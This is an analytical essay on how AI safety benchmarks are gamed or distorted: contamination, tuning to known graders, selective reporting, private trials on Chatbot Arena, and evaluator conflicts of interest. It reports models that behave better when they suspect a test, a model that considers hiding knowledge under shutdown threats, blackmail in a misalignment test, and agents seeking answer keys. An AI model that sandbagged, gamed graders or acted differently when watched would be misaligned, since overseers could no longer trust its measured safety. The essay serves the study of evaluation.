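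Contamination on tests of dangerous abilities makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Meta's April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a possible case. Meta uses MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle machine-learning competitions, to help judge whether a model could speed up AI research. On 30 of these competitions, Claude Opus 4.6 earned medals in 52.0% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.7%, compared with 15.8% for Meta's Muse Spark. Meta read transcripts and concluded that the two rivals sometimes seemed to recall winning solutions, but it does not estimate how many medals this explains. Meta kept the competitions out of two later stages of Muse Spark's training, but this precaution does not cover the initial training on web text.

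### Training on the items or their style

A developer that deliberately trains the model in the example on a whole public test can expect it to score 99.5%. This is fairly easy to expose, because the model will do worse on new prompts.

Training on the style of a test is harder to detect than training on its published requests. A developer can write thousands of new requests that resemble the published ones in subject, length and phrasing, then train the model to refuse them. Most safety training works in a similar way, so it is hard to distinguish gaming from legitimate training. A reasonable criterion is whether the model also improves on requests that don't resemble the test. To check this, an evaluator needs a test of the same construct written by someone else, because new prompts from the same template would still resemble the original test.

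Meta's results for Muse Spark and its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, allow a rough check of this kind. On AgentDojo, a public test of resistance to hidden instructions, Meta reports that the rate of successful attacks fell from 11.9% to 0.7%. On ART, the closed test run by Gray Swan, it fell from 6.1% to 0.3%. Both rates fell by about 95%, which suggests that the improvement extended beyond the public test.

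The results for disallowed requests are less consistent. Attacks on StrongREJECT v2, Meta's in-house test, succeeded 25.2% of the time with the older model and 0.5% with the newer one, a fall of 98%. On FORTRESS, the closed test run by Scale AI, the risk score fell only from 20.2 to 12.3, or by 39%. The two tests use different requests, attacks and scoring rules, so the gap doesn't prove that Meta trained too narrowly. But a gap like this could arise from narrow training even though the public can't see the StrongREJECT v2 items, because Meta can. (In April, Meta had reported 44.6% for the older model on a test with the same name, so the procedure or the settings must have changed.)

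Meta also ran public and private tests of requests for help with hacking. If training on public items had inflated Muse Spark 1.1's scores, its advantage over its rivals should be larger on the public tests than on the private ones. The table gives Meta's reported percentage of attacks that succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1 without the extra safeguards around the model. The public tests used conversations of up to ten turns.

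| Test | Items | Muse Spark 1.1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Misuse Chat | Private | 5.7% | 31.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Catastrophic Cyber Misuse | Private | 5.9% | 3.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Poly-Guard Bench | Public | 11.2% | 28.1% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| CyberBench | Public | 9.0% | 17.0% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| RedCode | Public | 12.0% | 15.0% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Muse Spark 1.1 had its largest advantage on one private test and did worse than Gemini on the other, so these results give no sign that it gained from having seen the public items. Memorising those items would not have helped much anyway, because Meta used them only as starting points for an attacker model that adapted its requests as it went.

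Muse Spark 1.1's large advantage on Cyber Misuse Chat may partly come from Meta's choice of what to disallow. With no attack, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 12.5% and 11.2% of the requests, while Muse Spark 1.1 answered none. The requests resemble ordinary professional questions, and other companies may allow more of them. A developer that trains a model on its own policy and tests it against that policy has an advantage over its rivals, even if no test item appeared in the training data.

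### Tuning to a known grader

A developer that knows how a grader works can train a model to pass the grader's checks instead of making it safer. Even without the test items, the developer can collect its own harmful requests, run the grader on the model's answers and reward the answers that pass.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 30 of 500 prompts, a rate of 6%. A grader that misses 20% of unsafe answers and never flags a safe one reports 24, or 4.8%. The developer then trains the model with this grader. The model still gives 30 unsafe answers, but it now adds warnings or phrases its help indirectly, so the grader misses 60% of them. The reported rate falls to 12, or 2.4%, though the model is no safer.

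Correcting for the grader's known errors would not fix this, because the training has changed the error rate. An evaluator who still assumed that the grader missed 20% would estimate the true rate at 3%, when it is 6%. People would have to label a sample of the new model's answers to find the new error rate. Al Hasan and Biswas found that graders disagree most about answers that mix help with warnings, so the possible gain is large.

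Metrics scored by simple rules are especially easy to game. Meta's tests of needless refusals count a refusal when the model uses a phrase such as "I cannot help with that". A developer could lower this rate by training a model to give vague, useless answers without such phrases. Meta probably didn't do so, since Muse Spark 1.1 refused 10.1% of harmless hacking questions in chat, while none of its three rivals refused more than 2.2%.

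An owner can make a grader harder to fool by adding a second check. When Meta reviewed the answers that the original StrongREJECT grader scored as most harmful, up to 30% were false alarms, including some that did not address the question. Meta therefore added another model to check those answers against criteria written for each request. This should reduce false alarms, but the second model checks only answers that the first grader flagged, so it can't find the harmful answers that the first grader missed, which are the ones a developer would exploit.

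AI agents have also sought out answer keys or scoring rules during tests.

### Choosing which scores to report

A developer can also mislead readers with accurate scores. It can run many tests and publish only the flattering results, or run one test on many versions of a model and publish only the best result, much as some companies did on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

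Chance alone can make the second method work. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a model on a hidden test of 500 prompts. Each version has a true safe-answer rate of 95%, and their failures are unrelated. The standard deviation of a single score is about one percentage point, and the best of the ten will score about 96.5% on average. This is higher than the contaminated model's 95.65%, and the developer can achieve it without seeing the test items or making the model safer. The owner of a hidden test can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or publishing all of them.

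The choice of settings also affects scores. On Meta's in-house test of sycophancy, Muse Spark wrongly agreed with users or failed to correct them in 62.9% of cases in its quick mode and 57.9% when it reasoned for longer. The rate was 50.1% with the Meta AI product's instructions and safeguards added. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 50.9% and 51.9%, so Muse Spark looks clearly worse in quick mode but slightly better with the product's additions. Meta published all three figures and argued that the product is what users encounter.

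A single test can also produce more than one measure. CIMemories tests whether a model reveals personal information only where it is needed. Muse Spark shared 72.7% of the details that its tasks required, the best result of four models, but it revealed 78.3% of the details in at least one situation where it shouldn't have, the second-worst result. GPT-5.4 revealed 5.1% inappropriately but shared 42.1% of what it should have. A less open company could have published only the measure that suited it.

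### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness can raise a score if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Researchers usually look for this awareness in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and call it "voiced" if it appears there. The voiced rate is a minimum, because some awareness goes unmentioned.

Keeping test items private doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, ran its own internal tests on Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. In its reasoning, Muse Spark often called the scenarios alignment tests and named organisations such as Apollo Research. It may have learned about this kind of test from published research without having seen the items.

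Meta then used a language model to search Muse Spark's reasoning on other tests for signs of suspicion. The table combines the results from alignment tests, which concern how a model behaves, with those from public chemistry and biology tests.

| Test | Items | Reasoning that voiced suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench, single exchange (requests to deceive someone) | Public | 35.8% |
| DeceptionBench, longer conversation | Public | 35.6% |
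| ImpossibleBench (coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat) | Public | 12.0% |
| AbstentionBench (unanswerable questions) | Public | 8.5% |
| CharXiv Missing Images (questions about absent pictures) | Public, altered by Meta | 7.0% |
| IHEval (conflicting instructions) | Public | 6.8% |
| Underspecified Intent | Internal | 2.2% |
| Underlying User Intent | Internal | 0.4% |
| Sycophancy | Internal | 0.2% |
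| WMDP, chemistry questions | Public | 2.1% |
| WMDP, biology questions | Public | 0.9% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | Public | 0.5% |

Kili Technology says that Muse Spark voiced suspicion in 19.8% of public samples and 2.0% of internal ones. Those figures appear in the summary of Meta's report, but the detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%. The 17.6% figure matches the average of the six public alignment rates in the table. Meta does not explain why the summary and the detailed section differ.

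The 17.6% figure averages the rates from the public tests, and the two versions of DeceptionBench raise it considerably. The other four average 8.6%. Counting every answer equally instead gives 9.9% for the public alignment tests and 1.2% for the three internal ones in the table. By any of these measures, the model voiced suspicion several times as often on the public tests.

### Is publication the cause?

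Kili Technology calls the gap "largely a data provenance difference", meaning that the model had not seen the internal items. Meta more cautiously suggests that Muse Spark's training data may have included public discussions of the tests, or that the internal scenarios may have seemed more realistic.

The chemistry and biology results suggest that publishing a test is not enough on its own to raise suspicion. These tests are public and mostly consist of exam-style questions, yet the rate of suspicion never exceeded 2.1%, slightly below the rate for Underspecified Intent, which is internal. The rate was zero on Meta's four sets of chemistry and biology requests that the model should refuse.

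The groups of tests differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of publication. DeceptionBench asks a model to help mislead someone, which looks like a test of ethics whether or not the item is public. Meta's sycophancy test draws partly on real conversations, so it should look more natural. On the alignment tests, Meta also looked for signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, while on the science tests it looked for signs that the model suspected its abilities were being tested.

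The low science rates don't show that Muse Spark was unaware of being tested either. When Meta asked it directly whether tasks came from a safety test, it answered yes for 33.1% of the chemistry and biology tasks and 66.0% of the loss-of-control tasks. Muse Spark could therefore identify many tests when asked. But all these tasks came from tests, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how well Muse Spark could tell tests from ordinary use.

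Results for Muse Spark 1.1 also vary widely among public tests. Meta found voiced suspicion in 6.5% of answers on the honesty test MASK, 29.1% on DeceptionBench, and 75.0% on Agentic Misalignment, in which a model acting as an office assistant can keep its job or its goals only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. Developers and researchers have had access to all three tests, so access can't explain the large differences, which probably come from how contrived the situations look.

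In a fair experiment, researchers would publish a random half of one large set of similar items and keep the rest secret. They could then compare suspicion on the two halves in models trained before and after publication. If suspicion differed between the halves only in the later models, publication would be the likely cause.

### Does voiced awareness change behaviour?

Suspicion inflates a score only if it changes what the model does. Meta compared answers in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion with its other answers on the same test, and reports a significant difference on three tests. The abstract describes this as 3 of 20 evaluations, but the detailed analysis covers only 10, apparently because the 20 include tests on which the model voiced no suspicion.

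In all three cases, the model behaved better when it voiced suspicion that it was being tested. On AbstentionBench, for example, it correctly declined to answer 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57% otherwise. Since it voiced suspicion only 8.5% of the time, removing the suspicion would lower the overall score from about 59% to 57%, even if suspicion caused the whole difference. Suspicion may have caused none of it, because an obviously unanswerable question is both easier to decline and more likely to look like a test.

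The evidence on refusals is mixed. On DeceptionBench, which measures whether a model refuses to help with deception, Meta found that suspicion made no significant difference for Muse Spark or Muse Spark 1.1. Muse Spark complied with about 1% of single requests when suspicious and 2% when not (p = 0.092), and Muse Spark 1.1 complied with 0.2% and 0.6% (p = 0.387). Both models complied so rarely that even a strong effect could have lowered compliance by only a point or two, so these results don't rule out an effect on a test where models comply more often.

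Suspicion had a clearer link to behaviour on Agentic Misalignment. Meta reports that Muse Spark 1.1 took harmful actions in 0.3% of cases when it voiced suspicion and 4.1% when it didn't. The published rate of 1.1% might therefore be closer to 4% if nothing made the model suspicious, and that difference would be a serious error for anyone estimating a rare harm. Even 4% would be far below the older Muse Spark's rate of 47.7%, so voiced suspicion can't explain most of the progress, though unvoiced suspicion might explain more of it.

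These comparisons can't establish cause and effect, because Meta did not control when the model became suspicious. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) instead changed models' internal activity in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They cite two 2026 studies, by Fan and colleagues and by Joseph Bloom, in which voiced awareness of being tested accompanied more refusals and higher safety scores. Earlier experiments had suppressed this awareness inside a model, which then complied with more harmful requests. Feng and colleagues suspected that such interventions might also weaken refusal directly.

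The researchers studied QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and three versions of OLMo 3, another such model. They used a language model to mark the sentences in which each model said it was being tested, then looked for neurons (small units of the network) whose activity differed most between those sentences and the rest of the reasoning. They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity in the other sentences while the model answered new prompts. The rate at which the models said they were being tested, which had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across models and benchmarks, fell to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

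QwQ-32B also refused less often after the change, even in answers whose reasoning never mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues estimate that remarks about being tested explain only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. When the researchers kept the part of the neurons' output that pushes the model towards refusal, about half of the drop disappeared, while voiced awareness stayed low. The same neurons evidently contribute both to recognising a test and to refusing.

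This suggests that the earlier experiments may have overstated how much awareness itself increases refusals, but it doesn't show that awareness is harmless. The intervention also weakened an internal signal the researchers used to measure unvoiced awareness, which could explain part of the remaining drop. The estimates also come from a single model, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

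A model would game a test of dangerous abilities by doing badly on it. To see whether this happens, Meta told Muse Spark before six sets of chemistry and biology questions that its results would affect its future. In the mildest version, Meta told the model that the test would inform decisions about deployment, and in the harshest, that it would be shut down if it knew too much. The share of answers in which the model considered hiding knowledge as it reasoned rose from 2.2% to 15.2%. Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, but the fall was significant on only two of the six sets.

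Meta repeated the experiment with a version of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training. This model considered such strategies about twice as often under the harshest threat, in 30.1% of answers, but its accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. It usually discussed the threat and then gave the answer it believed to be right. When Meta explicitly told it to do badly, its accuracy fell by 32 points, so it could hide what it knew. The threats were in the instructions, not the questions, so keeping the questions secret would have made no difference.

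## What do company-run and closed tests gain, and what do they cost?

Closed tests keep their questions away from most of the people who might train models on them, though they cannot prevent every kind of gaming. A company that runs one can also pay experts, replace old questions and keep dangerous material off the internet. But outsiders have to trust the company, which often earns money from the developers whose models it tests.

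### What closed tests do well

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) warn against relying on private evaluators, but they grant that hidden prompts reduce contamination and make it harder to tune a model to a test. They also grant that paid experts can write unusual and challenging prompts.

Public tests often depend on goodwill for their upkeep, and four of the five benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed had never updated theirs. A company whose customers pay for useful scores has a reason to replace questions that every model answers correctly. Replacing them matters in the riskiest subjects, such as biology that could be used for good or harm. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, the family of formulas that includes the Rasch model, to tests of such biology and found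 that many tasks no longer revealed anything about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risks, so an evaluator who kept only the old tasks would miss those gains.

Test makers can get unseen questions by writing them from recent events. Scale AI's *SciPredict* tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, and its experts used only papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. A model whose training data ended before then can't have been trained on the results. Later models may well have been, so the company has to keep paying for new questions.

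Secrecy also lets an evaluator ask more dangerous questions, because the answer key never becomes public. Gray Swan keeps all its test items private, including those about chemical and biological weapons. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its public record of test results, Gray Swan says it does this to keep the items out of training data, but the secrecy also reduces the danger of asking about these weapons.

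### DualChem, a test built with the US government

In October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, which tests how models handle chemistry questions that could serve either research or harm. Scale built it with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them.

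Government experts advised on the scope and the question categories. The government also chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave protein synthesis as an example subject because the same process could make a good or a bad material.

Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model scored about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help. The assisted score is close to the average model's own score, so the participants may mostly have passed on the model's answers. Sehwag's announcement doesn't give the number of participants, so the 16-point gain is hard to judge.

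The models often identified that a question could have harmful uses but answered it anyway. Their ratings of the risk's severity agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

Scale published the models' scores, the subject areas and these findings, but withheld the test data. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn those particular questions. He said people could trust the results because the models had never seen the data. His stated reason for withholding the data was therefore contamination, although the test's subject would also have been a reason.

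Outsiders can still dispute the design, for example by asking whether a correct answer to an ambiguous question is a safety failure, since the person asking may be a student. But they can't see how ambiguous the 600 questions are, and the main finding depends on that. The models were right to answer if most of the questions could come from an ordinary chemistry course, but the same scores are alarming if most of them point towards a weapon. The government's advice on categories gives some reassurance, but it is not an independent check of each question.

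Scale ends its announcement with an advertisement for its data services, promising to match a customer's project with suitable experts. AI developers are among the main buyers of such services.

### Selling training data and grading the result

Bansal and Maini object mainly to this double role. They point out that Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while also evaluating their models. A company in that position has a financial reason to choose test questions that suit its clients. Even if it acts in good faith, its test questions may resemble the training examples it sold. Its annotators may write training answers and later judge models, and they are likely to prefer models trained on their own answers.

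Suppose a data company sells a developer 20,000 sample refusals, all short and ending with a helpline number. Its annotators come to think that a good refusal looks like this. When they later grade a safety test, they may mark down a rival model that refuses just as firmly but at greater length.

Bansal and Maini simulated the effect of shared annotators, using language models instead of people. GPT-4o stood in for one company's staff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for another's, because their Chatbot Arena ratings were almost the same. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies answered 805 new requests, and each judge chose the better answer to each.

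| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

GPT-4o rated the copies almost equally, but Claude rated the one trained on Claude's answers clearly higher. On the Elo scale, which converts wins into ratings, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude judged.

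Bansal and Maini report a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the two may judge differently. But changing the judge moves 93 votes in both cases, and the percentages differ only because the researchers divide 93 by 721 for GPT-4o and by 885 for Claude. Without a neutral judge, the experiment also can't show whether GPT-4o, Claude or both were biased. It does show that changing the judge can turn a tie into a clear defeat without any dishonesty.

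Human annotators may behave differently. A large group with varied tastes could be less biased than a single language model, while a group trained on one company's guidelines could be more so. (Maini also lists an affiliation with DatologyAI, which itself works on training data.)

How much this bias can affect results depends on how a test is graded. Scale launched its SEAL leaderboards in 2024 with four tests. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, annotators judged answers on 16 criteria in the multilingual test, including style and harmfulness, and on 12 in the instruction-following test. The maths test only checked whether answers were correct, which left little room for an annotator's taste, but most safety tests require more judgement than that.

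Bansal and Maini describe a risk of bias in SEAL's rankings but say they did not see it in practice. The risk grew in June 2025, when Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. FORTRESS, Scale's test of risks to national security and public safety, covers models from both Meta and its rivals, and its scores show no obvious favour towards Meta. Scale Labs, Scale's research arm, lists risk scores of 5.78, 8.24 and 9.48 for the top three models, where lower is better. Meta reported 12.3 for Muse Spark 1.1.

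Scale publicly defends its approach partly on the technical grounds that its leaderboards combine private datasets, which prevent overfitting, with open ones, which make results easier to compare. The company also presents its closeness to developers as an advantage. Scale Labs claims that its history and large evaluation workforce give it "rare visibility" into how AI systems behave. This is plausible, since people who have seen thousands of failures probably write better questions. But knowing more about models doesn't remove an incentive to favour a client, which is what Bansal and Maini complain about.

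In September 2025, Scale added SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by the votes of unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries instead of the judgments of a small panel of experts (Bloomberg, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). But the voters still come from Scale's own pool, so if some of them also write training data, the overlap between the people who judge models and the people who write training data remains.

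Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and separate the staff who train models from those who test them, as banks separate departments with conflicting interests. Gray Swan has taken some steps in this direction. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. Anyone may reuse the results with credit. But the company also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of its 17 public benchmarks with Nvidia, which supplies chips to most of those laboratories. Readers can see the scores but can't check whether the questions favour anyone.

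### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

An evaluator can also favour some developers through its rules for taking the test. Chatbot Arena scores models by users' votes between pairs of unnamed models. It measures what people like, not safety, but any test that allows trial runs could favour some developers in the same way.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private, publish the best score and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

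To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Chance alone can explain the 17 points between the identical copies, and chance helps more as the number of trials grows. Suppose a developer tries n equally good versions, and each score is their true level μ plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. On average, the best score will be

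expected best score = μ + σ × c(n)

where c(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The Arena's margins of error for the identical copies were about ±20 points, which implies a σ of about 10.

| Versions tried | c(n) | Expected gain from luck if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 points |
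| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |

The best of 27 equally good versions should therefore score about 2.0 standard deviations above their true level. On the Arena, this would add about 20 points, slightly more than the gap between the identical copies. On a safety test with 500 prompts, if a company tested 27 versions that each had a true safe-answer rate of 95% and published only the best result, it would report a rate of about 97%.

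Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain is usually genuine. If true quality varied as much as the noise, the best of 27 versions would score about 28 points above the average, and about half of that gap would reflect better quality. Singh and colleagues ran their own simulation but give incompatible accounts of its result, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

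Private trials also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Developers can evidently train a model to suit the style of a live test without knowing its future prompts.

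The Arena's operators rejected the main charges when the study appeared. They said all developers were welcome to submit models for testing and that nobody was treated unfairly just because another developer submitted more. Eight of the study's 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few contests.

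Letting every developer test private versions on the same terms would answer the complaint about favouritism, but the published scores would still be too high. Singh and colleagues want the operators to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. By the calculation above, limiting a developer to a single batch of three would reduce the gain from luck from 20 points to about 8. The operators could remove that gain entirely by scoring the released model only on votes cast after the trials.

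### A test whose funder had the answers

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create the maths test FrontierMath and had most of the problems and solutions in advance. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced its o3 model and reported that it scored just over 25% on the test. Earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding until the day of the o3 announcement.

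The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch AI complained about it on the forum LessWrong in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The Decoder reported that, according to the post, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most thought only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the organisation should have insisted on being open with its contributors.

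According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 questions and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. OpenAI denied having used the problems to develop o3. When the arrangement became public, nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed o3's claimed score of 25%. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who wrote that Epoch AI had not "independently verified" the claim.

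A holdout set of 50 questions could expose a model that had memorised the rest, but it might miss a smaller advantage. If a model scored 25% on the 250 questions its developer had, its score on the other 50 would have to be about 13 points lower for the difference to be statistically significant.

Epoch AI has since become more open about the arrangement. It now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and it links to a conflict-of-interest statement. After corrections in 2026, the benchmark contains 338 problems. Epoch AI has published 12 of them and normally reports scores on the private ones.

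Epoch AI has also adopted a different rule for a newer collection of unsolved problems. On its *FrontierMath* page for that collection, it offers to sell access to the programs that check solutions, and uses the money to help pay for more problems. It promises to give everyone access on the same terms, with no exclusive deals. A university group may not be able to afford the fee, but no single company can buy an advantage over its rivals. OpenAI keeps its exclusive access to part of the original set under the old contract.

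### Hidden questions still reach the developer

Even without such a contract, a developer can keep a copy of every question an evaluator sends through its interface. The evaluator keeps the answer key and the grading rules, but the developer can ask its staff or a stronger model to write good answers to the questions. For a test of refusals, the developer hardly needs the key, because it knows the model should refuse.

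*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) calls this "indirect data leaking". The review searched published research for test data that researchers had sent to OpenAI's models under terms that allowed the company to train on it. It found about 4.7 million samples that OpenAI could have used, but this doesn't prove that the company used any of them. Developers can promise not to train on what evaluators send, but evaluators can't easily check whether they keep that promise.

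Developers with more models in a test also see more of its prompts. On Chatbot Arena, a developer that hosts its own model can collect every prompt users send it. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of the prompts when they had one version in the Arena and 19.4% when they had three. A developer whose models run on someone else's servers can ask the Arena's operators for only 20% of the data from its models' contests.

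An evaluator can slow the exposure by sending only part of the test each time. If each run uses a random 100 of 500 questions, the developer will on average have received 1 − 0.8^k of the test after k runs. That is 67% after five runs and 89% after ten, so a developer that releases a model every month would have nearly the whole test within a year.

Testers could also hide their prompts among ordinary customers' requests, but this works poorly for safety tests. A developer's misuse monitoring should detect hundreds of questions about chemical weapons from one account. Testing a model before its release also requires special access, so the developer knows who is testing it.

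Evaluators can run open-weight models on their own computers, which avoids the problem. For other models, they should assume that the developer may have kept any question they sent, unless they use technical methods that protect both sides' secrets. They can add new, equally difficult questions to each run and compare the scores on old and new ones. If a model does clearly better on questions its developer has already received, those questions need replacing.

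## How do industry groups publish their safety benchmarks?

MLCommons, an industry group, publishes some of the prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark and keeps the other prompts and the grader secret. The group grew out of a community of engineers who compared the speed of AI hardware, and it had more than 125 members by the end of 2024, according to AIwire (2024). Employees of Google, Meta and other companies helped write AILuminate, which is also used to grade chatbots from Google and Meta.

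### From version 0.5 to version 1.0

MLCommons released version 0.5 of its AI safety benchmark in April 2024, with 43,090 test items and an open tool for running them. It made the items with a program that fills gaps in template sentences with different phrases. This makes it easy to build a large test, but many of the items end up nearly the same. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of version 0.5 found problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and that they listed these problems with possible fixes. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on version 1.0.

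MLCommons released version 1.0 of its benchmark in December 2024, with 24,000 prompts in English. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that MLCommons considered more than 25 possible suppliers and hired three to write new prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to defamation. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate one who knows a few ways around a refusal. MLCommons divided the prompts at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category.

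MLCommons describes the practice set as public, but only a tenth of it (1,200 prompts) is openly available to download, under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. The group supplies the rest on request. It keeps the official set secret and holds other prompts in reserve to replace official ones.

MLCommons also keeps its grader secret, including which language models it consists of, what data they were trained on and how it combines their results. A developer that had the grader could build it into a chatbot and block every answer that would fail. The software that runs the test is free under the Apache 2.0 licence, so outsiders can inspect how it collects and counts answers, but not how the official grader judges them.

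Ghosh and colleagues also list ways the benchmark could mislead people and show which remedies MLCommons had adopted. For example, MLCommons had forbidden suppliers to sell the same prompts to several customers, but it had not searched the web for copies of the prompts or collected prompts from real use. Outsiders can learn a good deal about the benchmark's weaknesses from this list without seeing the secret prompts.

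### From a hazard to a grade

Under the benchmark's written rules for the "specialized advice" category, a chatbot commits a violation if it agrees that a user should put a whole pension into one company's shares, but the same answer passes if it adds that the user should consult a professional. The rules tell graders not to consider whether the advice is true, so good advice can also fail if it lacks a disclaimer. This makes grading much easier because nobody has to check the facts, but it also lets a developer lower its violation rate in this category by adding a standard warning.

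The grader, a group of language models that work like a jury, then labels the answer as violating or not. To train some of these models, MLCommons hired two companies to label sample answers. Three people judged each answer, and the majority decided the label. The models MLCommons considered included safety filters from Meta, NVIDIA and Google. Using several models reduces the risk that one will favour its own developer's chatbot, but outsiders can't check whether this worked.

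The violation rate S is the percentage of answers that the grader labels as violating. MLCommons compares it with the rate of a reference system:

S* = S (tested system) / S (reference system)

MLCommons sets the reference rate at the worse score of the two safest "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. Ghosh and colleagues do not give a number for this rate, so the last column of the table uses an assumed rate of 2%, or 240 of the 12,000 official prompts.

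| Grade | Rule | Violations allowed if the reference has 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% | 0–12 |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 | 13–120 |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121–359 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 | 360–719 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more | 720 or more |

A system with 132 violations has a rate of 1.1%. Dividing that by the reference rate of 2% gives an S* of 0.55, which earns a grade of Good. With 12 fewer violations, the system would have earned a Very Good. A different random draw of prompts could easily change the count by that much.

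Only AILuminate's Excellent grade has a fixed standard. The other grades depend on how safe the best small open models are, so a chatbot's grade can fall from one version of the benchmark to the next even if the chatbot hasn't changed. In the English results on MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page, Google's small Gemma 2 9b is graded Very Good and OpenAI's GPT-4o is graded Good. Both grades use the same reference, so GPT-4o must have had the higher violation rate. This doesn't make Gemma the better product, because AILuminate doesn't measure usefulness, and a chatbot that refused everything would do very well on it.

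### How false alarms distort the grades

Ghosh and colleagues designed the grader to miss as few unsafe answers as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms to achieve this. They argue that false alarms affect the grades much less than the scores, because they also affect the reference system. That is true for a system about as safe as the reference, but false alarms also move the grades of very safe and very unsafe systems towards the middle.

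If the grader catches every unsafe answer but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and the reference system's true violation rate is 1%, its measured rate will be 1% + (1% × 99%), or 1.99%. The table shows the effect on four other systems.

| True rate | Grade it deserves | Measured rate | Measured S* | Grade it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 1.00% | 0.503 | Good |
| 0.2% | Very Good | 1.20% | 0.60 | Good |
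| 1% | Good | 1.99% | 1.00 | Good |
| 3.5% | Poor | 4.47% | 2.24 | Fair |

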